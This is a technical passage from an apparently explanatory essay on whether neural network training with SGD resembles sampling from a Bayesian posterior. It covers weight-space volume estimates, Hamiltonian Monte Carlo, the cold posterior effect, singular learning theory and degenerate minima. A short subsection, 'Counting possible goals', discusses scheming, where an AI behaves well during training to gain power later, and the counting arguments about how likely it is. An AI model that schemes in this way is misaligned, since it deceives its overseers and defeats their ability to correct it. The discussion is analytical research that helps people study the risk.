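Yoshida and colleagues assume labels without noise, a target that the network can compute exactly and a smooth activation of a kind that excludes ReLU. They also prove that networks close to an exact fit have small errors with high probability. In an experiment with deep linear networks, they used Guess and Check to find 1,000 approximate fits for each training set size, and the test losses agreed with the predicted threshold. Guessing required too much computation for LeNet on MNIST, so they trained 2,000 networks with Adam instead. That experiment is weak evidence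 about random fits because Adam may favour some fits over others, although they report similar results from a search method that does not use gradients.

### The volume around one trained network

Volume estimates also exist for much larger networks, but they cover only the region around one trained network. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measure how far they can move the network's weights in random directions before its predictions change by a set amount. They use these distances to estimate the region's "local volume", which is the probability that random starting weights would fall inside it. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate is about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

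In high dimensions, a few unusually long directions contribute nearly all of the volume, and random sampling almost never finds them. The simplest version of the method therefore underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by favouring directions that seem flat based on Adam's running averages. They say it is still unclear how close the improved estimates are to the true volume.

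They trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10 normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for mistakes on a separate set of images. Both reached low training loss, but the poisoned network generalised worse and had a smaller local volume at the end of training. Its volume had been larger for much of the run, but fell below the normal network's after around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the validation images and on the separate set diverged strongly from each other. The language model's local volume also shrank as it learned.

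The comparison is consistent with the idea that complex functions occupy less space, but it does not test the volume hypothesis directly. That hypothesis is about the total volume of good solutions relative to bad ones, which depends on the number of regions as well as their size. If good regions were a thousand times larger than bad ones but bad regions were a million times more numerous, bad solutions would still fill a thousand times more volume. Guess and Check measures total volume, whereas local volume is closer to the measures of flatness discussed earlier.

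Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training samples from the posterior, is probably false for real networks. They prefer a version in which training samples fairly between valleys but not within them. To test it, they suggest estimating the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. That volume is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour. Mingard and colleagues estimated the same probability by counting runs.

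### Counting possible goals

Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates may one day help to detect scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training to gain power later. Counting also features in arguments about how likely scheming is. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the argument that many more possible goals would lead a capable system to scheme than would lead it to behave well for other reasons, so training for good behaviour may well produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope object in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that similar reasoning would predict that networks never generalise, because most functions that fit the training data are wrong elsewhere. One reply is to count settings of the weights, or short programs, instead of functions or goals. Counting weights supports a prediction of scheming only if SGD finds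 each kind of goal roughly in proportion to its volume, as a sampler would, and if goals that lead to scheming fill more volume than other goals. The objection requires only that the parameter-function map or SGD favours some goals so strongly that the number of goals of each kind is a poor guide to which kind training produces. Concluding that scheming is unlikely would also require evidence that the favoured goals don't lead to scheming, and experiments on small image classifiers don't provide it.

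## Trained networks compared with the computed posterior

Guess and Check samples a posterior exactly, but only for very small training sets. Markov chain Monte Carlo can handle tens of thousands of examples, although no one can prove that a run on a neural network has reached its target distribution. If SGD samples the posterior, one SGD run should resemble one draw from such a sampler, and the averaged predictions of many runs should resemble the posterior average.

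### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides without friction over the surface

$$U(w) = N L(w) - \log p(w),$$

which is the negative logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant. In each iteration, the algorithm gives the particle a random Gaussian momentum $m$, follows its motion for a fixed time and proposes its final position as the next sample. Exact motion would conserve the total energy $E = U(w) + \tfrac12\|m\|^2$. A computer has to take finite steps, which change the energy slightly, so the algorithm accepts the proposal with probability $\min(1, e^{E-E'})$, where $E'$ is the final energy, and otherwise keeps the old position. This check makes the posterior the exact stationary distribution.

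HMC can travel much further in one iteration than Langevin dynamics can in one step. If the target for a single weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\alpha$, the particle oscillates:

$$w(t) = w_0\cos(t/\alpha) + \alpha m_0\sin(t/\alpha).$$

After a quarter of a period, at $t = \pi\alpha/2$, its position is $\alpha m_0$. This no longer depends on the starting position $w_0$, so it is a new, independent draw.

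The method takes a lot of computation because each small step along the path needs the gradient on the whole training set. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) applied it to a ResNet-20 on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of $10^{-5}$, a quarter period takes 70,248 steps. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. This took about 61 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for their SGD runs. Each sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU processors.

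### The cold posterior effect

An earlier study used a cheaper sampler and got a discouraging result. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled with minibatch gradients, momentum and injected noise. They varied the temperature $T$ of the distribution

$$p_T(w) \propto p(w \mid D)^{1/T}.$$

The posterior has $T = 1$ on this scale, and lower temperatures concentrate probability on the settings that were already most probable. In the three-setting model from the discussion of Bayes' rule, lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the third setting's probability from 54% to 62%.

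For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average over samples at $T = 1$ predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD. Accuracy improved greatly at temperatures below 0.1, and even at $T = 10^{-4}$ the average was better than both the $T = 1$ average and the SGD network. For a recurrent network on the IMDb film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues call this improvement at temperatures below 1 the cold posterior effect. It is awkward for Bayesian theory, because sampling at $T = 0.1$ amounts to counting every training example ten times and also narrowing the prior.

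The effect matters for SGD because, as Wenzel and colleagues show, their sampler at $T = 0$ is exactly SGD with momentum when the step size is constant and the weights are not rescaled. In their experiments, the best predictions therefore came from moving away from the posterior and towards SGD.

Near a minimum, the posterior has variance $1/(Na)$ along a direction with curvature $a$, which raises the expected training loss by $1/(2N)$ whatever the curvature. With 50,000 examples and 10,000 curved directions, a typical posterior draw has a training loss 0.1 above the minimum, so it can fit the training data noticeably worse than an SGD solution in the same valley. Cooling the posterior to $T = 0.1$ reduces the excess to 0.01.

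Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler for errors. On small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior, its results agreed closely with HMC and were best at $T = 1$, as theory requires. On the real tasks, low temperatures remained best at every batch size. They then suspected the prior, because a ResNet-20 with weights drawn from it assigned nearly all images to the same few classes. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the advantage of low temperatures.

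They also trained a network with SGD, switched to the sampler for 500 passes and then switched back. SGD recovered its original accuracy, so sampling had not moved the weights to a region where SGD could no longer find a good solution. This fits the calculation above, in which the two methods differ in how low they go within a valley, although equal accuracy doesn't prove that the weights stayed in the same valley.

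### Augmented images and curated labels

Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the effect to data augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues trained on randomly flipped and shifted images, which provide more information than the originals, but their likelihood counted each image only once. A lower temperature partly corrects for this. Izmailov and colleagues reran the earlier study's code on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation, using two kinds of normalisation layer:

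| Normalisation | Training images | Accuracy at $T = 1$ | Accuracy at $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Augmented | 87.46% | 91.12% |
| Batch | Original | 86.93% | 85.20% |
| Filter response | Augmented | 85.47% | 89.63% |
| Filter response | Original | 84.27% | 80.84% |

Cooling helped only with augmentation and otherwise did harm. On the IMDb reviews, which were not augmented, HMC was most accurate at $T = 1$ among six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. The two groups still disagree about one of the original experiments, which removed augmentation and batch normalisation together. Wenzel and colleagues call it slightly inconclusive but say that cooling still helped, while Izmailov and colleagues say the same plot shows near-optimal results at $T = 1$.

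Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, blames the likelihood for a different reason. The makers of image datasets leave out ambiguous pictures. Suppose that $S$ people label each picture independently and that it enters the dataset only if they all agree. The probability that a picture enters with label $y$ is then

$$P(y \mid x, w)^S,$$

and not $P(y \mid x, w)$. If one setting of the weights gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.4, a single label favours the first setting by a factor of 2, but agreement among three people favours it by a factor of 8. Raising the likelihood to the power $S$ has the same effect as tempering it at $T = 1/S$, so the cold posterior may be closer to the correct one. The match is only approximate, because the usual set-up ignores the rejected pictures, which also carry information.

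Aitchison tested this on galaxy photographs, each classified by about 50 volunteers. He trained one set of networks on a random selection and another on a curated set of the galaxies that volunteers agreed on most. Cooling changed the test error by a factor of about three on the curated set, but by only about 20% on the random one. He applied random rotations to both sets, so augmentation alone doesn't explain the difference. Adding random errors to CIFAR-10 labels also removed the effect, and adding more reversed it.

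In another test, Aitchison trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with about 50 human labels each. The effect nearly disappeared, but this is weaker evidence because 50 labels per image make the likelihood about 50 times as strong, much as cooling does. Aitchison expects the effect to have several causes, including poor priors and sampling errors. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) supports that view by reproducing the effect with curation alone, with data augmentation alone and with the prior alone.

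### Single draws and averages

The long HMC runs allow a more direct comparison with SGD. Izmailov and colleagues trained all methods on the same unaugmented CIFAR-10 images and tested them on clean images and on versions with 16 kinds of corruption, such as added noise. They measured agreement, the percentage of test images to which a method gives the same label as HMC. For HMC itself, they compared one chain with the other two.

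| Method | Clean accuracy | Clean agreement | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, averaged samples | 89.64% | 94.01% | 70.91% | 86.00% |
| One SGD run | 83.44% | 85.48% | 71.04% | 72.01% |
| 50 SGD runs, averaged | 88.49% | 91.52% | 76.99% | 79.29% |
| SGLD, averaged samples | 89.32% | 91.54% | 78.80% | 77.99% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45% | 88.75% | 75.40% | 75.47% |

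The ensemble of SGD runs came closer to HMC than did mean-field variational inference, a standard Bayesian method that fits an independent Gaussian distribution to each weight. The ensemble was also about as close to HMC as the SGLD sampler was. This gives some support to the claim that runs from random starts approximate the posterior, but the support is limited because accurate classifiers agree on most images anyway. Two classifiers with accuracies of 89.6% and 88.5% must agree on at least 78% of the images.

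The posterior average beat one SGD run by 6.2 percentage points on clean images, but it combined hundreds of networks. Izmailov and colleagues report that individual HMC samples do worse than SGD solutions because they have a higher training loss, and that averaging more than makes up for this on clean images. If SGD sampled from this posterior, its individual runs would do no better than the HMC samples. An ensemble of SGD runs can therefore come close to the posterior average even though its members are not samples from the posterior.

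The size of this discrepancy depends on the task and the likelihood. In the comparison from *Statistical physics of deep learning* mentioned at the start, single draws and networks trained with Adam had similar test error. Under Mingard and colleagues' 0–1 likelihood, every draw classifies the whole training set correctly, so if draws do worse than SGD on test data, a poorer fit to the training set can't be the reason.

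A single SGD run without augmentation is also a weak baseline. Wenzel and colleagues' SGD network, trained with augmentation on all 50,000 images, reached 92.22% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than the HMC average. Posterior averaging therefore beats SGD when both use the same unaltered images, but not when SGD is trained as practitioners normally train it.

On corrupted images, the HMC average and one SGD run were equally accurate within the variation between runs, and the SGD ensemble was 6 points more accurate than HMC. At high levels of corruption, a single SGD network did better than the HMC average. Single HMC samples were especially sensitive to corruption. For a small network on MNIST, at one level of added noise, SGD was nearly 60% accurate, while a single HMC sample was about 20% accurate. Lowering the HMC temperature to $T = 10^{-3}$ eliminated this difference.

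A linear model shows how an exact posterior can be this fragile. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and $x_2$ is zero in all the training data. The posterior for $w_2$ then keeps the full spread of the prior, while SGD started from zero keeps $w_2$ at zero. Now suppose corruption sets $x_2$ to 3 in a test input, and the correct answer doesn't depend on $x_2$. With a prior variance of 1/5, a single posterior draw has a typical error of 1.3, while SGD's prediction doesn't change. Averaging the predictions of many draws removes this error in a linear model, but not necessarily in a network.

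### Whether the chains sampled the posterior

One critic of the HMC study argues that its chains cannot have sampled the posterior. The critic assumes that no method can use data better than Bayesian updating, and says that the HMC ensembles generalised worse than networks trained with SGD. The critic also says that the chains mixed well in function space but not in weight space, where the posterior is defined. The critic concludes that the chains jumped between valleys and spent too much time in small ones, whose solutions generalise poorly.

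On clean CIFAR-10 images, the HMC average was more accurate than both a single SGD run and the SGD ensemble, and Izmailov and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-100 and IMDb. Individual HMC draws, however, were less accurate than SGD networks. On corrupted images, the SGD ensemble was more accurate than the HMC average, and so were single SGD networks at high levels of corruption.

Bayesian updating is also unbeatable only under certain conditions. The theorem concerns the posterior average, and it assumes that the true weights come from the prior and that all labels, including the test labels, come from the likelihood. In the three-setting model, after two labels of "1", the Bayesian prediction of 0.65 has an expected loss of 0.65 on the next label, compared with 0.70 for the optimiser's prediction of 0.8. If the third setting is the true one, the optimiser does better, with an expected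 loss of 0.50 compared with 0.55, but it does worse on average over true settings drawn from the prior.

There is no reason to think that the true classifier of photographs is a ResNet with independent Gaussian weights. Augmentation and curation can also make the likelihood wrong, and corruption changes the test data. But a wrong model does not always favour cooling. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the cold posterior effect occurs only if the posterior underfits, meaning it fits the data less closely than it should. Because the model may be wrong, poor results at $T = 1$ don't by themselves show that a sampler has failed.

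Izmailov and colleagues measured how well their chains mixed using a statistic called $\hat{R}$, which is roughly the variance of all the chains pooled together divided by the average variance within one chain. It is close to 1 if the chains cover the same range. $\hat{R}$ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDb. It was also small for most weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling from different distributions over the weights.

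Poor mixing in weight space doesn't settle whether the predictions were wrong. Reordering ten hidden units gives 3,628,800 settings of the weights that compute the same function. A chain that stays near one of these settings fails to mix in weight space but can still produce every function with the right frequency. However, good mixing in function space doesn't prove that the chains sampled the posterior correctly. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that all three chains could agree perfectly and still be wrong if they missed a region with most of the posterior mass.

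The proposed mechanism is less plausible than the general doubt. In the long run, HMC's acceptance check makes moves between any two regions equally frequent in both directions. If one valley has nine times the posterior mass of another, a chain in the smaller valley is therefore nine times as likely to cross as a chain in the larger one. Frequent jumps would bring the time spent in each valley closer to its share of the posterior mass. A more likely problem is that the chains cross too rarely, so the regions they cover depend on where they start.

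The predictions also show some sign of incomplete mixing. The chains disagreed with one another on 6% of clean images but on 14% of corrupted ones. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) concludes that even the best available methods, with impractical amounts of computation, do not represent the posterior faithfully. It also reports that networks with only some random weights predicted as well as fully random ones, and sometimes better, across eight datasets. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a sampler has covered the full posterior.

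Recent work is more optimistic about the feasibility of sampling but keeps this caution. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested samplers on deep non-linear networks across several datasets and priors, and describes network sizes and training sets of 10,000 or more as feasible. It also warns that a chain's measurements can look flat even when the chain still needs exponentially long to reach equilibrium. Izmailov and colleagues decided when to start collecting samples partly by checking that accuracy had levelled off, which cannot detect this problem.

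*From Global to Local* (2025) proposes the more modest goal of sampling the posterior only around one trained network. It tests samplers on deep linear networks, where the exact learning coefficient is known from theory. This coefficient is the exponent that describes how the volume of low-loss weights shrinks. Minibatch samplers such as SGLD recovered useful local information in these tests, although no theorem guarantees that they can cover the whole posterior.

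## Degenerate minima and the path of training

The posterior near a trained network is hard to sample partly because it isn't Gaussian. The Gaussian approximation fails along directions with zero curvature, which are normal in neural networks. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues attribute these directions to symmetries, redundant weights and scale invariance. Minima with such directions are called degenerate.

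Dropping the flat directions and keeping the Gaussian for the others works at only some degenerate minima. It works for the two-weight model that predicts $abx$ when the target is 1, because every exact fit has one curved direction and one flat one. If the target is 0 instead, the loss is $\tfrac12(ab)^2$ and the exact fits form two lines, $a=0$ and $b=0$. Every second derivative is zero where the lines cross, so dropping the flat directions would leave nothing, even though the loss rises in every direction except along the two lines. *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023) makes the same point about deep networks, where counting flat directions does not capture the degeneracy. The paper measures it with a quantity from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to extend Bayesian statistics to such models.

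### The learning coefficient

Let $w^*$ be a minimum, and let $\mathrm{Vol}(\epsilon)$ be the prior probability of the nearby weights whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by at most $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

$$\mathrm{Vol}(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number that adds a weaker, logarithmic correction.

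With one weight, a flat prior and the loss $w^2$, the interval where the loss is at most $\epsilon$ has length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With the loss $w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. Dividing $\epsilon$ by 10,000 therefore divides the length by 100 for $w^2$ and by 10 for $w^4$. The second derivative at $w = 0$ is zero for both $w^4$ and a constant loss, but $\lambda$ is $1/4$ for $w^4$ and $0$ for a constant loss.

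If all $d$ weights have positive curvature at the minimum, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. Degeneracy makes $\lambda$ smaller, so $2\lambda$ acts as an effective number of parameters. For the loss $\tfrac12(ab)^2$, $\lambda$ is $1/2$ everywhere on the lines $a=0$ and $b=0$, and the multiplicity is 2 where they cross and 1 elsewhere on them. Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave $\lambda$ unchanged, so Dinh and colleagues' rescaling objection to sharpness does not apply to $\lambda$.

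### Watanabe's free energy

The Bayesian free energy of a region $R$ around $w^*$ is the negative logarithm of its posterior mass before rescaling. Watanabe's formula gives it for large $N$:

$$F_N(R) = -\log\int_R e^{-NL(w)}\,p(w)\,dw = N L(w^*) + \lambda\log N + O(\log\log N).$$

The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior mass. The term $\lambda \log N$ arises because the posterior concentrates on weight settings whose excess loss is at most about $1/N$, and these settings have a total prior probability of about $N^{-\lambda}$. When $\lambda = d/2$, the formula reduces to the older Bayesian information criterion, which adds the same penalty for each weight.

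This is also the lowest free energy that a distribution confined to the region can have. The free energy here is the one that Langevin dynamics lowers, with the temperature set to 1 and the negative logarithm of prior times likelihood as the loss.

The formula predicts that the posterior can move abruptly between regions as data accumulate. Suppose a simple region has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one but a learning coefficient 5 lower. The free energy of the simple region minus that of the complex one is then

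$$0.01\,N - 5\log N + C,$$

where $C$ is roughly constant and depends on the prior and the shapes of the regions. The posterior favours the simple region when the result is negative.

| Examples | Cost of higher loss | Saving from lower complexity | Difference if $C = 0$ | Difference if $C = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 11.5 | −11.4 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | −24.5 | −4.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | 53.9 | 73.9 |

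With $C = 0$, the posterior favours the simple region up to about 4,170 examples and the complex one after that. The change is sharp, since another 500 examples move the odds from even to more than 80 to 1. With $C = 20$, the posterior first favours the complex region, then the simple one despite its higher loss, and later the complex one again. The formula is meant for large $N$, so the first row is only illustrative. If the two regions fit equally well, the posterior eventually favours the one with the lower learning coefficient.

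The learning coefficient also controls how well Bayesian prediction generalises on large datasets. Larsson (2026) notes in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* that this result requires, among other conditions, that the model can represent the true distribution and that the loss is real-analytic, meaning that near each point it equals a convergent power series.

### Data and training time

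These results describe how a posterior behaves as the number of examples grows. An SGD run instead changes over time on a fixed training set, so it can be in a region with little posterior mass just because it has not left yet. Larsson also points out that singular learning theory depends on the shape of the expected loss on new data, whereas SGD moves over the loss on the training data.

SGD can also stay near a degenerate point for a long time. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) explains that SGD can be slow even when the loss has no bad local minima, because a degenerate saddle point may have no direction of negative curvature. Suppose gradient flow starts 0.01 from a stationary point and moves steadily downhill until it is a distance of 1 away. This takes 4.6 units of time if the loss is $-w^2/2$, 99 if it is $-w^3/3$, and about 5,000 if it is $-w^4/4$.

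Degeneracy also affects samplers. *From Global to Local* cites a 1996 result by Roberts and Tweedie, who showed that Langevin steps of fixed size fail to converge for certain distributions whose log density is a polynomial with degenerate critical points. For example, with the loss $w^4/4$, a step without noise multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta w^2$, so the weight grows in magnitude at every step once $w^2$ exceeds $2/\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.01, this happens when the weight is more than about 14 from the minimum, and random noise will eventually carry it that far.

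### The order of two limits

Theories of SGD often take the limits of infinite training time and zero noise, and the answer depends on which limit comes first.

Suppose Langevin dynamics starts in one of two equally wide valleys. The other valley is 0.1 units of loss deeper, and the barrier between them rises 1 unit above the starting valley. At a temperature of 0.1, the long-run odds in favour of the deeper valley are $e^1$, or 2.7 to 1, and the time to cross the barrier is of order $e^{10}$, or 22,000. At a temperature of 0.01, the odds rise to 22,000 to 1, but the crossing time rises to about $10^{43}$. The process therefore ends in the deeper valley with certainty if the time goes to infinity before the temperature goes to zero, but never leaves the starting valley if the temperature goes to zero first.

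*What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) points out that continuous models of SGD cannot describe its long-run distribution over the whole landscape, because they approach their stationary distribution exponentially more slowly as the learning rate falls. The paper therefore analyses SGD's discrete steps and finds that, in the long run, SGD visits the region of critical points exponentially more often than any other region.

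An experiment in *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer et al., 2026) shows why this matters for comparing trained networks with a posterior. Attention is the part of a language model that determines how much each position in a text draws on the other positions. Lavie and colleagues trained a single attention layer to output the previous token at every position. They reduced the posterior over attention patterns to one or two numbers that measure how much the layer copies the previous token and how much it attends to all positions equally.

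For softmax attention, the standard kind, the posterior has two competing peaks. The theory predicts a sudden switch from uniform attention to copying at about 300 training sequences. Networks trained with Adam and samples from SGLD both switched at that point. For linear attention, a simplified kind, copying emerged gradually in both the trained networks and the samples.

In the theory's limit, the posterior concentrates on a single pattern, so a successful optimiser and an accurate sampler should return the same one, and the agreement cannot show that Adam samples. Gradient descent can also stop at a local minimum, so Lavie and colleagues trained several networks at each dataset size and reported only those that reached the global minimum. All the softmax networks reached it. For linear attention, this selection removed the runs in which the starting point mattered. The results therefore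 show where successful runs end, but not how often training succeeds. SGLD would weight the basins correctly without selection if it ran long enough to mix.

### Langevin noise along a set of exact fits

Larsson studies the case in which noise becomes small while the run stays among the exact fits. The process is

$$dX = -\beta\,\nabla V(X)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB,$$

where $V$ is the training loss, $B$ is Brownian motion and $\beta$ is large, which corresponds to a low temperature or a small learning rate. Larsson's example has the loss $V = x_1^{2k_1}x_2^{2k_2}$. With $k_1 = 2$ and $k_2 = 1$, this is

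$$V(x_1,x_2) = x_1^4\,x_2^2.$$

The exact fits again form two lines. Near the line $x_2 = 0$, away from the crossing, the loss is a multiple of $x_2^2$, so the learning coefficient is $1/2$. Near the line $x_1 = 0$, the loss is a multiple of $x_1^4$, so the coefficient is $1/4$, as it is at the crossing. Every point on both lines has zero loss, but the posterior puts more mass near $x_1 = 0$.

If the process starts on the line $x_2 = 0$ at $x_1 = 1$, noise pushes $x_2$ off the line and the loss pulls it back. This happens so fast that $x_1$ barely changes in the meantime. The coordinate $x_2$ therefore settles into a Gaussian with variance $1/(2\beta x_1^4)$, and the average of $\beta V$ is $1/2$. The force on $x_1$ is $-4\beta V/x_1$, so on average

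$$dX_1 \approx -\frac{2}{X_1}\,dt + \sqrt2\,dB_1.$$

The low-loss channel around the line widens in proportion to $1/x_1^2$ as $x_1$ approaches zero, and random motion carries the process towards the wider part. This pull grows without limit near the crossing. From $x_1 = 1$, the process reaches the crossing after half a unit of time on average.

On the other line, $x_1 = 0$, the same calculation gives a drift of only $-1/(2x_2)$. This is strong enough to bring the process back to the crossing from time to time but too weak to hold it there, so it keeps wandering along the line. It doesn't return to the first line, because the channel around $x_1 = 0$ has a width of order $\beta^{-1/4}$, compared with $\beta^{-1/2}$ around $x_2 = 0$. At $\beta = 10^8$ these are 0.01 and 0.0001, and their ratio grows without bound as $\beta \to \infty$.

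For general real-analytic losses, Larsson derives a candidate limit in which the process moves to increasingly degenerate exact fits and ends at the most degenerate ones it can reach without leaving the set of exact fits. The posterior also favours these fits, but it includes regions not connected to the starting point, which this process never reaches.

The argument for the example is heuristic. Larsson's general theorem proves that certain expressions characterising the process converge, but not that the process itself does, and it leaves open how the motions on different sets connect. It also excludes networks with non-analytic activations such as ReLU. Its most important assumption for SGD is that the noise is equally strong in every direction.

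### Degenerate directions that trap SGD

A model that predicts $a^2b\,x$, trained on examples whose target is 0, has a loss proportional to $a^4b^2$, which is zero on the lines $a = 0$ and $b = 0$. Every example's gradient is also zero on these lines, so minibatch noise vanishes there and ordinary SGD stays at the first exact fit it reaches. If it reaches $b = 0$ first, it has no tendency to move to the more degenerate line $a = 0$.

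Adding label noise does produce a drift towards the line $a = 0$, but its speed is proportional to $a^3$. The drift therefore weakens near the line, while the drift from Langevin noise gets stronger. With a single input of 1, labels of 0.5 or −0.5 at random and a learning rate of 0.1, $a$ falls from 1 to 0.5 in roughly 600 steps and takes another 2,400 to reach 0.25. On the line, the gradient is zero whatever the label, so a run that reached it would stop, whereas Langevin dynamics would spread out along it.

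*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (Corlouer and Mace, 2024) studies SGD on toy landscapes of this general kind. According to the summary in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026), SGD slows down along degenerate directions, whereas Langevin dynamics does not, and it can get stuck partway along one, unlike a Bayesian learner. SGD may therefore end up in a region that the posterior favours, but with its runs distributed differently from the posterior within that region.

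Something similar happens in larger networks. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) studies invariant sets, which SGD cannot leave once it enters them. For example, if two hidden units have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical gradients from every minibatch and stay identical. A ReLU unit without a bias stops changing once its incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. The paper reports that gradient noise attracts SGD to some of these sets, and that trained deep networks often contain vanished or redundant units. Under a posterior with a Gaussian prior, exact duplicates have probability zero. The paper also uses this attraction to explain why a long early phase with a large learning rate improves later generalisation, so the early part of a run affects the final network.

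### A posterior corrected for accessibility

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to include slow movement in the Bayesian description. They treat the low-loss weights as a porous material through which a run diffuses. In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the start grows as $t^{1/2}$, but they find that it grows more slowly late in training. They describe this by

$$\text{distance} \propto t^{\,d_s/(2\lambda)},$$

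where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient of the region and $d_s$, the spectral dimension, says how fast the run reaches new weights. The volume that it has reached after time $t$ grows as $t^{d_s/2}$.

The speed of diffusion at a length scale $\xi$ is then $D = \xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s}$, and the local steady state of SGD has the density

$$p_s(w) \propto e^{-L(w)/D}.$$

With cross-entropy loss, $p_s(w)^{ND}$ is proportional to the likelihood, so multiplying it by the prior gives the posterior:

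$$p(w \mid D_{\text{train}}) \propto p(w)\,p_s(w)^{ND}.$$

SGD therefore samples from a tempered posterior with a flat prior. The temperature is $ND$, compared with 1 for the ordinary posterior, and it depends on how easily a run can move through the region.

The derivation assumes that batches are large enough that errors in the gradient estimates do not dominate, that diffusion speed is about the same in every direction late in training, and that the learning coefficient is constant in the region. It also requires a steady state. The conference version, *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026), says that the local steady state may not exist and limits the claim to plain SGD.

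Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the diffusion law by tracking the weights of language models and image classifiers. They continued training the language models on their original data, and fine-tuned the image classifiers first with an adaptive optimiser and then with SGD at a low learning rate.

| Network | $\lambda$ | $d_s$ | Exponent of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32 | 21.4 | 0.33 |
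| TinyLlama-15M | 76.1 | 48.3 | 0.32 |
| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 |
| ResNet18 | 72.05 | 0.57 | 0.004 |
| ResNet34 | 73.5 | 0.62 | 0.004 |
| VGG16 | 159.7 | 0.14 | 0.001 |

A power law fitted all six closely. With an exponent of 0.33, the weights move about 10 times as far in a run 1,000 times as long, compared with 32 times under ordinary diffusion. With an exponent of 0.004, they move only 3% further. The theory also predicts that $d_s$ never exceeds $\lambda$, as the table shows. Because the researchers calculated $d_s$ from the measured exponent and $\lambda$, this result means only that the weights spread no faster than in ordinary diffusion.

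Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared SGD with a posterior more directly. They trained many identical small networks on artificial two-dimensional data, approximated the posterior with SGLD and grouped the solutions into clusters. One cluster had a larger share of the SGD solutions than of the posterior. After the correction, the two distributions nearly matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

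The match is less impressive than it looks from this number. The researchers set $\xi$ to 0.5 after checking which values brought the theory closest to the observed SGD solutions. This choice affects even the direction of the correction. If $\lambda$ is 1.5 times $d_s$, then $D$ is 2 at $\xi = 0.5$ but 0.5 at $\xi = 2$. The formula applies within a region where $\lambda$ is constant, but the test compares several clusters. The evidence also comes from one small artificial task.

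Corlouer and Mace's finding is a problem for the assumption that SGD reaches a steady state. If runs stop partway along a degenerate direction, their final positions depend on where they entered it, and no choice of temperature can make the distribution of those positions match the posterior.

### Learning in steps

Runs whose end point depends on their history suggest a third view, that training is a path-dependent process rather than optimisation or sampling. On this view, the result depends on the starting point, the order in which the network learns things and when training stops, so it cannot be determined from an objective or a target distribution alone.

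Deep linear networks show what such a path can look like. By the growth law for matrix factorisation described earlier, gradient flow from small starting weights learns large singular values before small ones. For two layers with balanced starting weights, Corlouer and colleagues give the size at time $t$ of a singular value $\sigma$ whose target is $s$:

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\dfrac{s}{\sigma(0)}-1\right)e^{-2st}}.$$

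If three singular values start at 0.001 and have targets of 2, 1 and 0.5, they reach half their targets at times 1.9, 3.5 and 6.2. Between one singular value's rise and the next, the loss falls slowly while the weights pass near a saddle point. Stopping training at time 2.5 gives a matrix close to rank one, with singular values of 1.83, 0.13 and 0.01.

Corlouer and colleagues added SGD noise to this picture, using a continuous model whose noise depends on the weights. The noise in each singular value peaks before the network has fully learned that value. Without label noise, it then disappears, and the final distribution is the single point that gradient flow reaches. With label noise, it persists, and the final distribution is roughly proportional to $e^{-L/T}$ for some temperature $T$. In experiments with a six-layer linear network, gradient descent and SGD both learned five singular values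 from largest to smallest, although SGD took longer.

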